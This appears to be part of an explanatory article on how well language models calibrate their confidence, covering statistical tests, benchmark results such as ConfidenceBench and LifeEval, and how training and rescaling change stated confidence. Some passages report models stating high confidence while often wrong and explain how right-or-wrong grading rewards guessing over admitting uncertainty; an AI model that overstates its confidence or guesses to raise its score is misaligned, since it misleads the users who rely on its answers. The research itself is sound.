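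A stated confidence of 100% causes a different problem. Taken literally, it means that one wrong answer disproves calibration with certainty. But the answer may have been marked wrong only because of a labelling mistake in the test, or the model may have rounded up from 98%. Researchers can reasonably treat 100% as 99% or 99.5%, provided they decide this before they see the results.

It is also hard to show that a model is right more often when it states 95% confidence than when it states 90%. Even if its answers at those values are right 95% and 90% of the time, a test needs about 430 answers at each value to detect the difference with 80% power.

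### Repeated runs on the same question

Researchers often run a model several times on each question. These tests assume independent outcomes, so counting every run as a separate answer would be a mistake, because a model that gets a question wrong once will probably get it wrong again.

Suppose a model states 60% confidence on each of 100 questions, answers each one ten times, and always repeats itself. It gets 50 questions right. The ten runs contain no more information than one, so the correct p-value is about 0.04. Treating all 1,000 answers as independent would greatly exaggerate the evidence of miscalibration, putting the model's accuracy more than six standard deviations below 60%.

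Real models usually fall somewhere in between. If the outcomes of any two runs on the same question have a correlation r, then m runs on each of q questions are worth about

q × m ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent answers. With r = 0.5, the 1,000 answers are worth about 180. Consistency resampling doesn't solve this, because calibration implies nothing about how often a model repeats its mistakes, and redrawing each run separately assumes that it never does so more than chance would produce.

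The easiest fix is to test one run per question. Researchers can also average the difference between confidence and outcome over each question's runs and treat each question as one observation. This uses all the data, but it tests only whether the model is overconfident or underconfident overall. In the shuffling test, they can keep each question's runs together and swap whole sets of confidences between questions. Questions about the same passage or image can cause the same problem, since one misreading may make the answers to all of them wrong.

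### Many comparisons

A study that tests five models with four prompts each has 20 chances of a false alarm. If all 20 combinations are calibrated and the tests are independent, the probability of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 64%. The Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold to 0.0025, but this reduces power, and small benchmarks rarely have power to spare. It is usually better to choose one main comparison in advance and present the others as exploratory.

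Reliability diagrams involve multiple comparisons too. Vaicenavicius and colleagues draw a bar for each bin that runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of 1,000 simulations. A calibrated model's point has about a 10% chance of falling outside any one bar. With ten bins, at least one point will fall outside its bar about 65% of the time, so one such point is weak evidence of miscalibration.

### Very large samples

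No real model is perfectly calibrated. A model that rounds its confidence to the nearest 5%, for example, can be off by up to 2.5 percentage points from rounding alone. A large enough test will detect such errors. Chatterjee and Barber show that their test's probability of rejecting a miscalibrated model approaches 100% as the number of answers grows, however small the error.

Lee and colleagues used T-Cal to test corrected image classifiers on 40,000 images, and it rejected the hypothesis that one with an ECE of 0.46% was calibrated. It also rejected a classifier with an ECE of 0.63% but not another with 0.71%, so a smaller ECE doesn't guarantee a higher p-value. Rejection also doesn't mean that a model is bad. When Vaicenavicius and colleagues tested a small network as it learned to recognize handwritten digits, they quite consistently rejected the versions with the best logarithmic loss.

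With large samples, even a tiny calibration error can be statistically significant, so users also need to know whether the error is big enough to matter. Lee and colleagues extend T-Cal to a null hypothesis that allows a small calibration error, but the allowance shrinks as the sample grows. Users need a fixed tolerance, which they can easily compare with a confidence interval for the gap between stated confidence and accuracy. If a model says 60% on 40,000 questions and is right on 59% of them, p is about 0.00005, but the 95% interval for its overconfidence runs from 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points, and few users would care about an error of that size.

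The same interval can support a claim that a model is calibrated well enough, which a high p-value can't do. If the tolerance is 5 points, the whole interval must lie within 5 points of zero. At a stated confidence of 60%, this requires about 370 answers, even when the observed accuracy is exactly 60%. With 100 answers, the interval extends almost 10 points in each direction.

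## How well calibrated are language models?

Published calibration errors for language models range from about 1 to 81 points. Much of that range comes from how hard the questions are, because many models state 80% or 90% confidence whether they get most of the answers right or hardly any. The best models adjust their confidence far more.

### Early results

An early study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), found that large models' token probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. The probabilities that models assigned to "True" and "False" were also a fairly good guide to whether their own free-text answers were correct. The researchers also trained models to predict whether they knew an answer before giving it. These predictions were less well calibrated on new types of question, but the predicted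 probability of knowing the answer rose when the prompt included a relevant source text.

Stated confidence looked much worse in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023). Models mostly stated values between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, and were right far less often than that. More capable models did better but were still far from calibrated. These results don't contradict those of Kadavath and colleagues, because the two studies measured different signals in different models. Kadavath and colleagues also worked mainly with models that had not yet been trained as chat assistants, and that training can change calibration.

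Later research has focused on stated confidence, partly because companies often don't reveal their models' token probabilities. These probabilities are also hard to interpret when a model reasons in writing before it answers. As Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, once the reasoning concludes that the answer is C, the model will almost certainly write C next, even if the reasoning was weak.

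Later work also showed that measured calibration depends heavily on the questions. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, gave six models 4,326 short factual questions. On a question about who received an engineering award in 2010, one model named the wrong scientist with 93% confidence. GPT-4o was right 35% of the time and had an ECE of 0.45. Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, was right 5% of the time and had an ECE of 0.81. When Chhikara added four answer options to each question, GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 73% and its ECE fell to 0.037, while Llama's accuracy rose to 44% and its ECE fell to 0.36.

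The options probably reduced the calibration error mainly by raising the models' accuracy closer to their average confidence, which hardly changed, rather than by making them better judges of themselves. If a model is overconfident at every level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. That sum is between 77% and 86% for all six models in both formats, while accuracy ranges from 5% to 73%. The sums are approximate because the models declined some questions.

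### ConfidenceBench

A more recent test uses the Brier score, so it rewards honest probabilities directly. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, wrote 200 four-option questions and kept them private so that models could not have seen them in training. There are 50 in each of four categories:

- spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up after someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over
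- mathematics in which one rounding error leads to a plausible wrong answer
- word lookup, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book
- "unknowable" questions, such as the colour of a kiosk on a certain street corner in Madrid on a certain day.

Fifteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered every question three times. The researchers asked them for a letter and a confidence rating in whole numbers from 0 to 100, and explained that 25 means a random guess. They also recruited one human tester, who could use the internet but had only a minute per question.

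Some models refused to answer, mostly on word lookup, where they often cited copyright. The researchers say they scored each refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would improve the scores of models that refuse the hardest questions. But the answer counts in their results table exclude refusals, which suggests that the scores may too. This matters most for GPT-5 Nano, which refused 19% of the time. Counting its refusals at the expected score for a random guess would raise its Brier score from 0.133 to about 0.143.

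The table below adds two columns to the published results: a(1 − a), the baseline for constant confidence, and the skill score, which is 0 for a model that matches that baseline.

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | a(1 − a) | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.28 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.50 |
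| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 High | 75.8% | 0.121 | 0.183 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 72.1% | 0.131 | 0.201 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.133 | 0.208 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5 Low | 74.9% | 0.141 | 0.188 | 0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.214 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.190 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.183 | 0.207 | 0.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.13 |
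| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 | 0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | −0.48 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview share the best Brier score. Gemini got more answers right and could have scored 0.143 by stating 83% confidence every time. Claude would have scored 0.182 with a constant confidence, so its stated confidence improved its score considerably more. The human tester has the highest skill score. The tester's accuracy in the four categories averages 66%, which doesn't match the overall figure of 70.5%, but the skill score is the highest with either number. One person with a search engine doesn't represent people in general, and the comparison with the models is loose.

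The last five models in the table scored worse than 0.1875, which a random guesser would get by always stating 25%, but that baseline is misleading because the guesser's accuracy is so low. A model that always stated its own accuracy, a, would score a(1 − a). Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better than that, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well. The clearest failure was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Almost all of its stated confidences were near 25% or above 80%, and its accuracy barely rose with its confidence. It was also one of the newest models in the test, so newer models aren't always better calibrated.

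A forecaster can score well here with little insight into individual answers. Suppose a forecaster had the human tester's accuracy in each category and knew only which category each question belonged to. Stating those accuracy rates as its confidence (88% on mathematics, 92% on spatial reasoning, 56% on word lookup and 28% on unknowable questions) would give a Brier score of 0.157, compared with 0.224 for stating 66% on every question. The leading models do much better than 0.157, but some of their discrimination probably comes from recognizing the type of question.

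### Reasoning effort and model size

GPT-5 has a setting for how much it reasons before answering. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that it scored 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort, where lower is better. Some extra reasoning seems to help, but the difference between standard and high is well within the variation between runs. The actual uncertainty is larger than that variation, because every run used the same 200 questions.

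The researchers conclude that larger models are better calibrated than smaller ones of the same generation. The evidence for this is fairly good for Claude and mixed for other models. Claude Opus beat Claude Sonnet in both generations where the version numbers match, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was far ahead of Flash-Lite. But a model that states high confidence gets a better Brier score just by being right more often, and larger models usually are. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Gemini 2.5 Flash on the Brier score but lost to it on the skill score. The smaller GPT-5 Mini and Nano had better scores than GPT-5 at low effort, though counting the refusals would erase Nano's lead.

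### Were the unknowable questions unknowable?

The models state 25% confidence on the unknowable questions but are right far more often. This counts as underconfidence, but it also raises doubts about whether the questions are unknowable. If nobody could know the colour of the kiosk, a model would be right about a quarter of the time. A higher score means that something in the question, the options or the model's general knowledge made some answers more likely than others.

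Clues to the right answer could come from several sources. For example, kiosks in Madrid may tend to be a certain colour. A person who knows the right answer and has to invent three wrong ones may also write wrong answers that look slightly less natural, and a model could detect this. The human tester got only 28% of these questions right, so any clues were not obvious to someone with one minute and a search engine.

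Luck could explain some of it too. With 50 questions and four options, a random guesser gets 19 or more right about 3% of the time. Running the model again doesn't do much to rule out luck, since it may make the same guess each time. But luck is a poor explanation if many models beat chance by a wide margin, unless they all tend to pick the same options.

The stated 25% is also hard to interpret. The prompt told the models that 25 means guessing at random among four options, so a model that detected no real evidence was following instructions when it wrote 25. To give a more accurate number, it would have to estimate how good its guesses are, which is a different skill from detecting that it is guessing. Giving models the options without the questions would be a useful check, because accuracy above chance would show that the clues are in the options.

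### LifeEval and the hard-easy effect

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people are most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues looked for this effect in 11 language models in a preregistered study, meaning that they committed to an analysis plan in advance. Five were reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. The other six were chat models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1.

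The models answered six sets of questions. Across all of them, average confidence was 9 points higher than accuracy, but the gap varied greatly. These are simple averages over the 11 models:

| Question set | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 96% | 91% | −5 |
| SAT (reading comprehension) | 94% | 82% | −12 |
| BoolQ (true-or-false trivia) | 82% | 92% | +10 |
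| LSAT (logic puzzles) | 59% | 84% | +25 |
| LifeEval (age at death) | 53% | 61% | +7 |
| HaluEval (judging a supplied answer) | 52% | 69% | +17 |

The models were about as confident on the logic puzzles as on the reading questions, even though they got 41% of the puzzles wrong and only 6% of the reading questions. The puzzles were easy for some models and hard for others. Four models got at least 95% of them right and had an average confidence of 94%. The other seven averaged 37% accuracy and 78% confidence, so their confidence mostly didn't reflect how often they were wrong.

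These comparisons have some weaknesses. The sets differ in many ways besides difficulty. To compare the models on the same questions, the researchers kept only those that every model had answered in a usable form, which removed 144 of the 230 logic puzzles. They also dropped 54 replies in which a model hedged with words such as "maybe", although these may have been among the most honest.

If researchers classify questions as hard because a model got them wrong, even a calibrated model will look overconfident on those questions. Difficulty therefore has to be measured independently of the model's answers.

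Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to solve both problems. In each question, they give the model an American's sex and an age the person has already reached, and the model must guess the age at death. It must also state how likely its guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables give the actual probability for any guess, so the researchers could compare the model's confidence with a known probability instead of a single right or wrong outcome. They adopted this scoring after preregistration and disclosed the change. Widening the range makes the question easier without changing anything else.

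The hard-easy effect was strong, with confidence too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. When the guess had to be within one year, average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability of being right was 9.6%. With a 20-year range, confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%.

If a model's confidence changes less than its accuracy between easy and hard questions, the model will be too confident on the hard ones, too cautious on the easy ones, or both, even without any human-like bias. Forecaster A in the running example is the extreme case, because its confidence never changes.

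The models differed widely in how much they adjusted their confidence to difficulty. The researchers measured how much overconfidence increases with difficulty, on a scale from 0 (confidence fully follows difficulty) to 1 (confidence doesn't respond to it at all). The reasoning models averaged 0.17 and the chat models 0.73. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996, so it was about equally confident however wide the range was. Average ECE was 0.037 for the reasoning models and 0.150 for the chat models.

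Differences in accuracy can't explain this gap, because ten of the 11 models scored between 53% and 55% on LifeEval, where even a perfect guesser would average only 56.8%. LifeEval therefore makes it possible to compare calibration between models of nearly equal accuracy, which most benchmarks don't allow.

Memorization could explain part of this result, because the life tables are public. A judge model found strong signs of specific values from the tables in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in almost none of the answers from Claude Sonnet 3.7. Claude still had an ECE of 0.037 on the 692 questions where the judge found no sign of the tables. So a model can do well on this test without reciting the tables, though memorization may have contributed to two of the best results.

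No fixed correction to stated confidence would calibrate every model. The reasoning model o3 was underconfident on all four ordinary question sets. On the reading questions, it was 76% confident and 98% accurate. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an ECE of 0.01 on the logic puzzles and 0.15 on the true-or-false trivia, where it was 99% confident and 85% accurate. Even for a single model, subtracting a constant from its confidence could help on one set of questions and hurt on another.

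### Reasoning models in medicine, law and finance

Reasoning doesn't guarantee good calibration. In *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) tested six freely downloadable reasoning models, with 4 to 33 billion parameters, on questions about medicine, law, finance, mathematics and general reasoning. The models produced 347,496 answers, each with written reasoning, to these test questions and a separate training set.

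Stated confidence had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.279 and an AUROC of 0.603, not far above the chance level of 0.5. The average Brier score was 0.307, which is worse than the 0.25 a model would get by always saying 50%. Using stated confidence to classify answers as right or wrong identified only 14% of the wrong ones.

Separate programs were also trained on thousands of graded answers to predict whether an answer was right, using either its text or the model's internal activity. The best AUROC (0.672) and the best ECE (0.148) came from different programs. Despite the advantage of this training, the programs were only modestly better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones than the models' own stated confidence. Medical entrance-exam questions were especially difficult, with accuracy hardly varying with confidence for nearly all methods.

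The results probably differ from LifeEval's because both the models and the task are different. In LifeEval, the difficulty is obvious from the question, since a 20-year range is easier to hit than a one-year range. Medical questions have no such cue, and a model that lacks the relevant fact may not detect the gap. The models in this study were also much smaller than the leading ones, and the researchers limited each answer to 4,096 tokens, which may have cut some reasoning short. The results are therefore weak evidence about the largest commercial models.

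### How often models guess

For many models released since these studies, the easiest figure to find is how often they guess. It comes from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics when it was introduced (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The company updated the questions in October 2026 and removed those that had become too easy, so older results aren't directly comparable with newer ones.

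Models may decline to answer, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

Artificial Analysis measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, instead of a partial one or none, on the questions it fails to answer correctly. In November 2026, this rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). The lowest rate on the company's leaderboard is 4%, for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

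Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the leaderboard, 79%. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67, so it must have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and given partial answers or none to the remaining 9%. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right, is therefore about 57%, although only about 13% of its full answers were wrong.

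A model can have a low hallucination rate even when many of its answers are wrong. Suppose it answers 10 of 100 questions, four of them wrongly, and declines the other 90. Its hallucination rate is the four wrong answers divided by the 94 questions it didn't answer correctly, or about 4%, even though 40% of its answers are wrong. A model that always declined would have a rate of 0. The third-lowest rate on the leaderboard, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, but that isn't evidence that it knows more than Claude Fable 5.2.

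The hallucination rate doesn't measure calibration, because it doesn't use confidence numbers. If Claude Fable 5.2 had stated 87% confidence on every answer it gave, its average confidence would have matched its accuracy on those answers, but its hallucination rate would still be 57%. If the invented model had stated 99% confidence on each of its ten answers, it would have been overconfident by 39 points, but its hallucination rate would still be 4%.

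The net score is closer to a test of confidence. A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one and declining scores zero. If a model has probability p of being right, answering earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, so answering raises the expected score only when p is above 50%. The score therefore depends on whether the model answers above 50% and declines below it, but not on whether it can distinguish 55% from 95%. A calibration test on the same questions would need a stated confidence for every answer, including guesses that a cautious model would otherwise withhold.

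## How does training change stated confidence?

Developers build a chat model in stages. Pretraining teaches a base model to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Instruction tuning then trains it on requests paired with good replies, and preference training pushes it towards answers that people, or programs imitating them, rate highly. These stages change both the model's token probabilities and the number it gives when asked how sure it is, but not always in the same way.

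### Why pretraining favours calibrated probabilities

Pretraining minimizes logarithmic loss, a strictly proper score. Suppose a base model answers questions with two options, puts 70% on its preferred option and is right 60% of the time. Its average loss is 0.696. Lowering every 70% to 60% would cut the loss to 0.673 without any new knowledge. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue that pretraining should already make such easy improvements, so base models should be calibrated.

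They prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no improvement of this kind remains. The claim that pretraining finds the easy improvements is partly conjecture. In longer answers, a model can become less confident in "Paris" only by shifting probability away from every sentence that leads to Paris, starting with the first word. Before it starts writing, it therefore needs some idea of how likely it is to say Paris. That is plausible for short answers but much less so when the model reasons in writing first.

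The experiments fit this account. Nakkiran and colleagues tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and measured confidence in an answer as the share of sampled answers that had the same meaning. Only base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably well calibrated.

This argument doesn't apply to stated confidence. When a base model writes "90% sure", it is predicting which number is likely to come next in such a text, and that number need not match the model's chance of being right.

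### How later training spoils them

OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report showed that the pretrained model's token probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice exam questions, and that later training made their calibration clearly worse.

Rewarding a model only for right answers can make it overconfident. Suppose option A has a 60% chance of being right and option B has 40%. Logarithmic loss is lowest on average when the model gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%. If training instead awards one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, a model that picks A with probability p earns 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p on average. This is highest at p = 1, so the best strategy is to give 100% to an answer that is right 60% of the time. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a similar explanation by Xie and colleagues, who link overconfidence to training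 that maximizes a reward.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference training, trains a model to widen the gap between the log-probabilities of a preferred and a rejected answer. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that with one label per pair, widening the gap lowers the loss however wide it already is, so the loss sets no limit on the model's confidence. If raters judged the same pair many times and disagreed, the loss would have a finite optimum.

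Huang and colleagues followed Llama 3.1 8B through a public training pipeline and asked each version the same 22,267 factual questions. This table shows the answers with a token-probability confidence of at least 95%:

| Training stage | Share of all answers at 95% or more | Wrong answers among them | Error rate among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.8% | 63 | 4% |
| After instruction tuning | 14.4% | 258 | 8% |
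| After DPO | 24.1% | 621 | 12% |
| After rewards for verifiably right answers | 28.5% | 852 | 13% |

A calibrated model would get at most 5% of these high-confidence answers wrong, and only the base model stays within that limit. The number of confident errors grew more than 13-fold, but much of that growth came because the model used high confidence four times as often. The error rate among high-confidence answers roughly tripled. Instruction tuning alone doubled it, so preference training isn't the only cause. The exact counts are doubtful, because other tables in the study give 23 and 38 confident errors for the same base model.

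### Does stated confidence get better or worse?

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied 30 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. On eight classification tasks, instruction-tuned models generally had higher stated and token-probability confidence than base models. Their stated confidence was also less well calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.287, compared with 0.191 for base models. Stated and token-probability confidence were only loosely related, with an average correlation of 0.135 across individual questions. Adding praise, criticism or irrelevant text to the prompt raised stated confidence and weakened the relationship further.

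Higher confidence can also improve calibration. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions on three sets of questions. On school science questions, Llama 3.1 8B was right 82.2% of the time both before and after tuning, but its stated confidence rose from 49.2% to 90.4%, going from 33 points too low to 8 points too high. Stated confidence rose in all nine comparisons, and its expected calibration error (ECE) fell in six of them. The ECE of the token probabilities rose in all nine, from an average of 0.049 to 0.132.

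Other studies also disagree about how training affects the calibration of stated confidence. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, found that instruction tuning consistently improved the calibration of stated confidence and worsened that of internal signals. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that tuned models were worse calibrated than base models when asked for their confidence in three different ways, regardless of chat format.

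Much of the disagreement probably comes from how confident the base models were before tuning. Zhang and colleagues showed their base models two worked examples, and the smaller models often rated their confidence 8 or 10 out of 10. In the study by Proskurina and colleagues, the base models' average confidence was below 50% in six of nine cases, although they were right more often than that. Tuning that raises confidence will improve the calibration of an underconfident model but worsen it if the model is already overconfident.

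It is also unclear whether users should prefer the stated number to the token probabilities. Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that preference-trained models' stated confidence could be better calibrated than their token probabilities, although *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) notes that it was still too high when researchers simply asked for it. In the newer comparison by Proskurina and colleagues, the tuned models' token probabilities had a lower ECE than their stated confidence in eight of nine cases and tied in the ninth.

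### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that ordinary grading encourages models to guess. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Developers who select models by their test scores will therefore favour models that guess.

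A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive to guess. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses w points and abstaining earns zero, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above w ÷ (1 + w). A penalty of nine points sets that threshold at 90%.

This argument concerns whether a model answers, and a model could guess while accurately stating 10% confidence. But a right-or-wrong grader ignores the stated confidence, so it doesn't reward the model for stating it accurately. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics with rewards for right answers but none for calibration. Its accuracy rose from 75% to 83%, while the AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.609 to 0.528. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, it got 5% right and had an ECE of 0.942, which implies an average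 confidence of about 99%.

### Rescaling confidence after training

The cheapest remedy leaves the model alone and corrects its numbers afterwards. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues popularized in 2017, divides a model's raw scores by a constant T before converting them into probabilities. For a single confidence c, the corrected value c′ satisfies

ln(c′ ÷ (1 − c′)) = ln(c ÷ (1 − c)) ÷ T.

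A T above 1 pulls confidence towards 50%. Developers choose the T that gives the lowest logarithmic loss on questions with known answers.

For forecaster C in the running example, the best T is about 3.2. It turns 99% into 81% and 80% into 61%, which lowers ECE from 0.295 to 0.20. AUROC stays at 0.8125 because ranking the answers by confidence gives the same order as before. With several answer options, that order can shift slightly because it depends on every option's score. Removing the evidence now lowers C's confidence by 20 points instead of 19, while accuracy still falls by 60 points.

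T also depends on which questions the developers use to fit it. If they used only questions with their evidence, T would be about 2.1, and C would look perfectly calibrated at 90%. Without the evidence, C would state 66% confidence and be right 30% of the time.

A more flexible correction, which also adds a constant to the right-hand side, could turn C into B. But no correction of this type can help A, because it would map every 60% to the same new number, and A's stated confidence still wouldn't vary with the evidence.

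### Training on the Brier score

Another approach is to train the model to state better numbers. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, have a model answer a question and then look at the probability qᵢ that it gives to each possible confidence i, from 0 to 100. The loss is the average Brier penalty over those numbers:

loss = Σ qᵢ × (y − i/100)²

The model minimizes the expected loss by putting all its probability on the confidence number closest to its true chance of being right. The developers only need to know whether each answer was right, not what confidence the model should have stated.

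Li, Wu and colleagues trained three models on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require several reasoning steps, and tested them on HotpotQA and four other sets. These are averages over the five:

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.277 | 0.108 | 0.592 | 0.674 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.378 | 0.287 | 0.616 | 0.686 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.439 | 0.188 | 0.522 | 0.681 |

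Unlike rescaling, this training improved the ordering of the answers. But on HotpotQA itself, Llama's ECE fell from 0.480 to 0.041 while its AUROC rose only from 0.688 to 0.738, so most of the improvement in ECE probably came from lowering confidence that had been far too high overall. The right level of confidence also depends on the subject. When Llama was trained on school mathematics instead, its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.231.

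### Confidence before and after reasoning

A reasoning model can state its confidence before it reasons, when the number can reflect only the question, and again afterwards, when it can also reflect how the reasoning went. Finlay and colleagues propose CALIBER, a method that trains the two numbers separately.

The model attempts each question several times. If six of eight attempts are right, one reward pulls the first number towards 75% on every attempt. Another pulls the second number towards 100% on the six right attempts and towards 0% on the two wrong ones. Both rewards use squared error. The model also earns a point for each right answer, since it could otherwise score well by giving wrong answers with low confidence.

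Using individual outcomes for the first number would make training noisier without changing the number's best value of 75%. Using the group's success rate for the second number would ignore how the particular attempt went. When Finlay and colleagues swapped the two targets, the 7-billion-parameter model did slightly better on mathematics, with an ECE of 0.024 instead of 0.028. On three non-mathematical question sets, the swapped version had a higher ECE at both model sizes.

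On mathematics, CALIBER's ECE for the smaller model was less than half the best alternative's 0.059. For the 30-billion-parameter model it was 0.022, almost the same as the 0.023 for a simplified version of CoCA, a method that asks for confidence only before reasoning. But the CoCA version's AUROC was 0.508, which means its stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. CALIBER's AUROC was 0.797. The researchers used the same mathematics questions to choose which version of each model to report, so these results are somewhat optimistic.

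The other question sets don't have that problem. On hard science questions, CALIBER's ECE was 0.093 for the smaller model and 0.025 for the larger one. On SimpleQA, it was 0.296 and 0.399, far better than before training but still poor. Reasoning also changed the smaller model's confidence only a little on these sets, raising it by an average of 5.0 points when the answer was right and lowering it by 3.6 when it was wrong.

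### When training lacks examples of low confidence

Confidence training can fail completely. Cacioli preregistered an experiment on Gemma 3 4B, a small model that stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions and got 57.2% of them right. Cacioli planned to ask 2,000 training questions ten times each, count the right answers, and train the model to state a matching confidence, from 5% for none right to 95% for all ten. To avoid teaching the model wrong answers, Cacioli kept only the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was right.

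This filter removed nearly all the low-confidence examples. The model learned to state 95% confidence almost every time, its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and its accuracy fell by 7.6 points. The project should have stopped at that point under the preregistered rules.

Cacioli then removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions, labelling this step exploratory. AUROC rose to 0.774. AUROC was 0.501 in a control that shuffled the confidence targets among the questions, so the model had learned from the targets and not just from practising the format. Accuracy still fell by 7.5 points.

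In nearly all of its answers, the rescued model stated a confidence of either 5% or 95%. It was right 22.3% of the time when it stated 5% and 77.1% of the time when it stated 95%. Because it used the two values about equally often, its average confidence of 50% matched its accuracy almost exactly, even though each value was more than 17 points off. Relabelling the two values as 22% and 77% would mostly fix these errors.

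Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own attempts, can run into a similar shortage. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, call the mix of confidence numbers a model states before this training its "confidence prior". In three models they examined, fewer than 5% of answers had a stated confidence below 50%. A model can only learn from numbers it tries, and they prove that training pushes a model towards a number in proportion to how often the model already states it.

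Suppose a model is right 30% of the time on some type of question and states its confidence as either 95% or 30%. If it states 30% once in a thousand attempts, training pushes it towards 30% about 250 times more weakly than if it stated both numbers equally often. If it makes eight attempts at a question, the chance that at least one states the better number is less than 1%.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, adds a stage of training on examples before reinforcement learning. Each example's target confidence is halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the outcome of that attempt, counted as 100% if right and 0% if wrong. At a success rate of 60%, right answers get a target of 80% and wrong ones get 30%, so the average is still 60%. The researchers then balance the examples across confidence values. They train on the reasoning only when the answer is right, so the model can learn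 low confidence from wrong answers without also learning bad mathematics.

Wang and colleagues tried this stage with five reinforcement-learning methods, and average ECE and AUROC improved for all five on both mathematics and general questions. With RLCR, which rewards right answers and subtracts the Brier penalty, ECE fell from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on general questions. They say that AUROC did not rise while they trained a model with RLCR alone, but in their test results it rose from 0.719 to 0.824 on mathematics. A narrow prior therefore seems to hinder learning without preventing it.

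### Would such training make confidence follow the evidence?

A proper score rewards sensitivity to evidence only if the amount of evidence varies during training. On all 100 questions in the running example, A has a Brier score of 0.24 and B has 0.15, so training would favour B. On the 50 questions with evidence, B and a forecaster that always states 90% both score 0.09. Training on those questions alone would not reward a model for lowering its confidence when evidence is missing.

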